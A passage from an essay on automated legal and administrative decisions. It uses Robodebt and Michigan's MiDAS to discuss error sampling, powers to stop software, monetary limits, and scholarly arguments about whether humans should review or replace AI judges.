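Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight. The software compared the income she had reported with tax records, which covered a longer period, often a whole year. If she did not supply payslips or other evidence, it spread the income from the tax records evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

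Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging her income over the year would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 and to owe back much of her benefit.

In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of a class action over the scheme and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or roughly A$1,970 each. Under the cost model's invented figures, a single decision about that amount would barely justify a $60 review.

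The total harm went far beyond the money involved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt removed most of the human checking. Staff had previously investigated income differences and could ask employers for records. The scheme moved that work to the people accused, who had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. More staff would not necessarily have solved the problem, because an official who followed instructions and averaged the income would have got the same wrong answer as the software.

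Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would be unlawful unless the law was changed. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so his rulings helped only the people who had brought those cases. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded a test case.

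The government announced in 2020 that it would repay the money. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it launched in October 2013. One of its methods spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks, which could make it look as if someone had worked while claiming benefits. The system then sent the person a questionnaire about the discrepancy, often to an online account she no longer used. If she didn't reply in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud.

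A fraud finding brought a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. So a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000, in addition to the damage to the person's reputation.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. It reported in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part. About 44,000 findings were false in total. The cases with human involvement may have differed from the others, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how much people helped, but even with human involvement, 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud.

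The agency had refunded about $21 million by then. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay a further $20 million in a settlement.

### Finding a shared error by sampling

Checking a random sample can expose a shared error at a small fraction of the cost of reviewing everything. Let q be the share of cases that a fault affects, r the chance that a checker recognises it in an affected case, and n the number of cases checked. The chance of finding it at least once is:

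1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5% of cases and the checker recognises it 80% of the time, each check has a 4% chance of revealing it. The chance that 100 checks all miss it is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%, so the sample reveals the fault with about 98% probability. Rarer faults need far larger samples:

| Share of cases affected | Chance that 100 checks reveal the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
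| 5% | 98% | 74 |
| 1% | 55% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 3,744 |

One wrong decision may look like an ordinary mistake, so the forum might need to see the same fault twice before it notices the pattern. For the fault that affects 5% of cases, 100 checks reveal it at least twice about 91% of the time.

Suppose software decides 10,000 card disputes a month, each worth $180, and a fault causes it to decide 500 of them wrongly. That costs customers $90,000 a month. Reviewing every decision at $60 apiece would cost $600,000, which isn't worthwhile even if the reviewers catch every error. Reviewing 100 decisions would cost $6,000 and would probably expose the fault within the month.

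The forum can also estimate how much harm a fault will do before it is found. If the forum checks a share s of all decisions, and checkers recognize a wrong decision with probability r, the fault produces an average of 1/(sr) wrong decisions up to and including the first one caught. With 1% of decisions checked and 80% recognition, that is 125 wrong decisions. The average is the same whether the fault affects 5% of cases or 0.1%, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but produces wrong decisions more slowly. Those 125 decisions cost $22,500 in total at $180 each, or $250,000 at $2,000 each, so the share of decisions checked should rise with the stakes.

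These calculations assume that a checker who misses the fault in one case may still recognise it in the next. But if her instructions contain the same mistake as the software, she will never recognise it. If there's a 20% chance of that, and she otherwise always recognises the fault, 100 checks will reveal it only about 80% of the time, and 10,000 would do hardly any better. Robodebt's averaging is an extreme example of such a shared mistake. The sample should therefore go to people who decide each case from the evidence and the law, preferably including some from outside the organisation.

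Canada already uses a form of sampling. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in employment insurance lists random manual checks of claims for which the system predicts no change in benefit. Officials would otherwise have the least reason to open these claims.

### The power to stop the software

Finding a fault achieves little if the software keeps running, as Carney's rulings showed. A forum should therefore decide in advance when to stop the software. For example, if two sampled cases show the same fault, the software could stop deciding cases of that type, and people could take over until somebody fixes the fault. The forum would also need records detailed enough to find every earlier case with the same fault, so that it could reopen those cases without waiting for complaints.

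The person with this power should not depend on the software's savings. The Australian government had counted on Robodebt to save more than A$1 billion, which gave the officials in charge a strong reason not to stop it. An outside auditor or regulator would be under less pressure but slower to learn about problems. Giving it the sampling results directly would help it learn about them sooner.

Complaints and overrides can reveal faults that a sample misses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, overrides and unexpected effects, and use them to correct the system. This catches some rare faults with little effort by the department, because the affected people report them. But it works badly for people who don't understand the decision or never receive it, such as the Michigan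 claimants whose questionnaires were sent to old online accounts.

### Fixed money limits

Despite its faults, the sum in dispute has a big advantage as a limit on automation, because everybody can see whether a case is above or below the limit. A rule that AI may decide disputes up to $3,000 takes no judgement to apply, and an outsider can check whether the forum obeyed it. A score like Canada's measures more of what matters, but the organisation makes many small choices in scoring that can lower the result by a level.

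A money limit is open to manipulation too, because people can change the size of a claim. If the builder in the bathroom dispute wanted AI to decide, perhaps because it is faster, he could file two $3,000 claims for separate instalments instead of one for $6,000. A benefits agency that wants to recover $3,900 could likewise issue 26 fortnightly debts of $150. It could also count only the original overpayment and leave out penalties, which made up most of what Michigan demanded.

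A company could try to avoid human review by relabeling a dispute without changing the sum. If a law requires a doctor to decide refusals on medical grounds, an insurer has a reason to record a refusal as a missing form or an excluded service. If a forum sends fraud cases to people, a bank could label a fraud accusation a "data mismatch".

A forum can block the simplest kinds of splitting by adding together all claims between the same parties that arise from the same contract or events, and by counting interest, fees and penalties. It can also look for an unusual number of claims just below the limit. If 400 claims fall between $2,900 and $3,000 and only 150 between $3,000 and $3,100, people are probably adjusting the amounts. That isn't always abuse, since a claimant may give up $50 to get a quicker decision. Somebody has to read a sample of the cases in the less protected category to detect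 relabelling.

Fixed limits also go out of date. At 3% inflation, a limit loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years, so people end up deciding disputes that the forum meant for AI.

Even if nobody manipulates the limit, it caps only the loss in each dispute, and a shared error can still repeat that loss thousands of times. The forum could therefore also set a limit on how much total harm from a single fault it is prepared to repair, and use this to decide how many cases to check. If it could afford to repay $50,000 and the average dispute is worth $1,000, it would need to find a fault within 50 wrong decisions. If checkers recognise the fault 80% of the time, the forum would have to check about 7% of all decisions to have a 95% chance of finding it in time.

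## Why require a human if the AI is more accurate?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a court's AI gets 1.5% of disputes wrong, while its judges get 4% wrong and cost $900 per decision. Over 10,000 disputes, keeping the judges costs about $9 million and produces 250 more wrong decisions. Anyone who still wants judges to decide has to explain what benefit they provide that justifies those additional errors.

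In *A Right to a Human Decision*, law professor Huq (2020) considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the worry that machines reason badly or ignore individual differences, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them justifies the right in general, although Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to granting it. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". An individual would find that right hard to use, because a customer who loses a dispute over a leaking shower knows her own case but would need figures on thousands of others to show that the system performs badly.

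### Judged by someone who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to outperform people eventually, so they base their argument on equality between citizens rather than on people's ability to catch errors. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that the two sides could in principle swap places, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be a defendant herself, and she judges with that in mind. An AI does not face that prospect, so they think the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until AIs can also be defendants.

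In a follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. An AI could give a tenant three extra weeks to pay. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably answer that this is only a lenient rule, because no one who might need the same favour chose to grant it. The tenant gets the extra time either way, so the argument will persuade only people who think it matters who granted it.

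Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if it matters because it stops judges from imposing burdens they would never bear, a court could test whether its AI is unusually harsh to some groups. This is a good reply unless being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, because no test could replace that.

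Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use criminal jury trials as their main case, and their argument weakens as disputes get further from criminal law. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to be sued by a debt buyer. When two construction companies dispute an invoice, neither is a citizen whose place the judge could take. Among civil cases, the argument seems strongest where someone could lose her home.

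### Circumstances that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends individual justice, the idea that an adjudicator should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can provide this. A risk score generalises from past cases, so it cannot allow for a fact its designers left out of the data.

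An AI can be more accurate than judges on average and still get every unusual case wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 disputes depend on something nobody foresaw, such as a builder missing an invoicing deadline because he was in hospital. The AI gets all 10 of those wrong, but only 5 of the other 990. Judges get 1 of the 10 wrong and 39 of the rest. Overall, the AI's error rate is 1.5%, compared with 4% for the judges.

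A forum can test whether an AI really behaves like this by running it on closed cases with unusual facts. An LLM, unlike a risk score, can at least read about the hospital stay. GPT-4o dismissed the sympathetic facts in the war-crimes appeal, but newer models might handle a real exception better. If they did, Binns's argument would have to rest on how the decision was made rather than on its result.

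People also generalise from past cases. A bank analyst who has read a hundred stories about teenagers and family tablets will judge the next one in light of them, and precedent requires judges to treat like cases alike. Freedom to make exceptions also has drawbacks, such as the racial disparity in how Virginia's judges used it.

The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman predict instead that AI will change what people expect from courts. They argue that AI adjudication will push courts away from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, and towards "codified justice". If they are right, public satisfaction with AI decisions in ten years will be poor evidence that the decisions allow for unusual cases, because people may have stopped expecting them to.

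### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for requiring a human is that a judge can be held accountable. The parties know who made the decision, and a judge can be disciplined or feel ashamed of a bad one, while an LLM can't. But judges are less accountable than they seem, because in most common-law countries a party cannot sue a judge for a mistaken ruling. Most of their accountability comes from published reasons and appeals, and a forum that uses AI can offer both. It could also promise to compensate people for the AI's mistakes, which courts rarely do for mistakes by judges.

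Adding a person to the process can make accountability worse, because that person may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. They absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height had a few minutes to work out what was happening. Much of the blame fell on them, although the automation had helped to create the situation.

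A reviewer of AI decisions could easily be blamed for errors she had little time to catch. If she has to approve 300 drafts in an eight-hour day, she gets 96 seconds for each. When one turns out to be wrong, the software's supplier can say that a person made the final decision, and the forum can point to her signature.

It would be fairer to assign blame according to how much control a person had, meaning their time, information and authority. The arbitrator in the Québec case had all three, while the Cigna doctors had the authority but reportedly hardly any time. The doctors deserve some blame for signing, but whoever designed the process and set its pace deserves more.

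### Who would develop the law?

Judges wrote much of the law that AI would apply. In 1921, New York's highest court decided by four votes to three that a builder could collect the last $3,483 for a country house, although he had fitted pipes from a different manufacturer than the contract required. Cases like this created the rule that a builder can collect payment for substantially finished work. An AI that matched most judges' views at the time might never have extended the rule.

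Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists should welcome AI judges. Textualists believe judges should apply the words of a statute and leave changes to the legislature. He imagines a new country in 2030 where elected people write the laws and an LLM called Judge.AI, which interprets texts far better than the median federal judge, applies them. Judge.AI also gives advisory opinions, so a builder could ask whether a planned shortcut would breach a regulation before taking it. That would be a real advantage over most courts, which rule only after something has gone wrong. But his example assumes that the AI is better, and it offers little guidance on areas such as contract law, where judges made many of the rules.

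Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would let AI make law as well as apply it if its opinions were persuasive enough. He argues that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and was secure against hacking, even though no human judgment produced its opinions. This standard suits the development of law quite well, because later judges also tend to follow a precedent when its reasoning convinces them.

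A persuasive opinion can be wrong. Judges in Volokh's competition would at least have a rival opinion to compare, unlike the people in the Harvard screening experiment. But an opinion could still win while leaving out the builder's best evidence. Poland's procurement exam came fairly close to such a test, and none of the models tested in 2025 passed its written part.

Giving every case to the same AI also carries a risk. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* warns that a shift of power to AI could threaten judicial independence and the separation of powers. Terry Carney could rule against Robodebt because the Australian government did not control how he decided. A government that supplied the courts' AI might be able to change thousands of future rulings with one update. This risk matters much more when someone sues the state than in a dispute over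 $180 shoes.

Small claims rarely set precedents, so a court could let AI decide settled legal questions and send new ones to judges. Somebody would still have to notice that a question was new. Judges would also see fewer ordinary disputes, so they might be less able to tell when an old rule had stopped working.

### Do people think AI judges are fair?

People may also be less willing to obey a court they consider unfair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how Americans see AI judges. Each participant read one story about a man named John, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail before trial, or a light sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. They described both the person and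 the algorithm as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how each change affected the average rating.

| Change | First study: 1,710 people, three stories | Second study: 5,086 people, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
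| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing helped the algorithm about as much as it helped the human judge. In the second study, an algorithm that held a hearing and decided in an understandable way scored no worse than a human who did neither. The gap between human and algorithm was not significantly larger for a manslaughter sentence than for a dispute over a camera, so this study gives little support to the idea that people object to AI more as the stakes rise.

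Chen and colleagues also asked participants about possible reasons for the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, while the feeling that John had a voice accounted for only 2%. These percentages depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, people might accept AI judges more once they see good evidence that the judges are accurate.

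However, the participants were reading about a stranger, and people who lose their own case may react differently. They also answered in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used an LLM.

Newer experiments find the same gap, and find that a human reviewer can close it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants that added a third option, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. This option eliminated the gap even when the judge barely reviewed the recommendation. It closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. An abstract of earlier results, the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reports that the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among black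 participants to begin with.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found much the same. Their 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, and decisions that combined the two as about as fair as human ones. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

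Giving reasons can also make automated decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on refugee transfers, nursery places and university admissions. Some participants saw no reasons, some saw only a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and others saw the general rule or an explanation of how it applied to the person. Explaining how the rule applied to the person raised fairness ratings for both human and automated decisions, but more for automated ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between them.

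### What a nominal reviewer adds

These experiments measured whether people accept a decision, not whether it was correct. Someone who approves every AI draft unread doesn't change the error rate. Yet the 2026 results suggest that her presence could make the court seem as fair as one run entirely by people, a risk Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, had already made a similar argument after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Requiring oversight can then make things worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Green proposes that agencies first show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight.

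A false sense of fairness could also lead people to appeal fewer wrong decisions. Suppose the AI gets 15 of 1,000 cases wrong, people appeal 9 of those, and every appeal succeeds, so 6 wrong decisions stand. If a judge's signature reassured some of those people and only 5 appealed, 10 would stand. The experiments did not measure appeals, so this is only a possibility, but it is worth checking before a court adds signatures to reassure people.

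A human who only nominally reviews an AI's decisions does little to satisfy any of the arguments for requiring a human. She could find herself in the losing party's position, but she has not judged his case. She has no time to notice unusual circumstances, and she takes the blame for a process she does not control. If a forum won't give her time to decide the case, it should tell the parties that AI made the decision.

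### People who get no decision at all

The opening example compares an AI with a judge, but many people's disputes would never reach a judge. Suppose 1,000 small firms have unpaid invoices that are not worth taking to a hearing. In 700 of these disputes the customer owes the money, so if no one decides them, 700 firms wrongly get nothing. If all 1,000 firms used an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases, only 100 outcomes would be wrong.

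The customers might see this differently. None of the 300 who owe nothing has to pay if there is no decision, but the AI would order about 30 of them to pay. Inexpensive decisions help whoever brings the claims, and in debt cases that is often a company suing thousands of people who never respond to the claim.

The Nation (2026) is sceptical of promoters who say AI will close the "justice gap" for people who cannot afford lawyers or cannot wait long for a decision. A government with cheap AI courts might stop funding judges, leaving human hearings to those who can pay for private arbitration. If the AI is more accurate, poorer people would at least get more accurate decisions, but they would lose everything else that a human might add. Improving access is a good reason to offer AI to people who would otherwise get no hearing, but it does not justify taking away human hearings that people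 already have.

### Consent and fresh decisions on request

Most of the objections are much weaker when two construction firms both choose the AAA's AI arbitrator, because the firms could have picked any human arbitrator and decided that speed and price mattered more.

Consent means less when it is given in the small print of a phone contract, or when the alternative is too slow to be useful. A builder who needs $6,000 to pay his rent has little choice between an AI's answer tomorrow and a judge's in 47 weeks. A defendant has usually not consented at all. The two parties also cannot consent for outsiders, such as customers with identical contracts that the AI will misread in the same way.

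A right to a fresh human decision on request protects more people. It may seem odd to offer one when judges are less accurate than the AI, but it can reduce mistakes for the same reason that appeals can. Suppose people ask for a judge in 60% of the AI's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones:

| In 1,000 disputes | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong AI decisions | 15 |
| Requests for a judge | 58 |
| Wrong AI decisions among the requests | 9 |
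| Mistakes by the judges, at 4% | 2.3 |
| Wrong AI decisions that nobody questioned | 6 |
| Mistakes left | 8.3 |

The AI was wrong in about 15% of the cases that people sent to a judge, so judges decided those cases more accurately even though the AI is more accurate overall. Letting people request a judge cut the total mistakes from 15 to about 8 and cost $52 per dispute, averaged over all 1,000 disputes. Judges might well find the nine cases that the AI got wrong in this group difficult too. If they got half of them wrong, about 12 or 13 mistakes would remain, which is still fewer than 15.

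The fresh decision by a person also addresses many of the reasons for requiring a human. The builder who was in hospital can tell someone why he missed the deadline, and that person will have time to listen and will be responsible for the result. If the court publishes some of these decisions, judges can keep developing the law.

But if people request a judge in only 9% of the wrong decisions, about the rate at which Californian debtors respond to claims, the total rises slightly to 15.7. The right to request a judge then does almost nothing for people whose cases the AI decided wrongly. A fresh decision may also come too late to undo the harm, as it did for Eldridge.

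Making requests free and not requiring reasons, as Germany does with objections to payment orders, would help some of them. The forum also has to decide who may ask. If either side can, a bank could demand a judge every time it loses and wear down customers who cannot wait. To prevent this, a forum could let individuals reject the AI's decision but not the companies they are dealing with, just as only the customer can reject a final decision in the UK's ombudsman system.

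Some people are unlikely to ask for a human judge, so the forum could assign one without a request when a home or someone's liberty is at risk. Replacing the AI with a less accurate judge in those cases would add mistakes on average. Instead, the forum could have the judge and the AI decide separately and bring in a second judge when they disagree. If 20 of every 1,000 disputes were this serious, the first judge would cost $18,000, or $18 per dispute across all 1,000. Before deciding, the judge should also try to reach the tenant, who may know something that isn't in the file.
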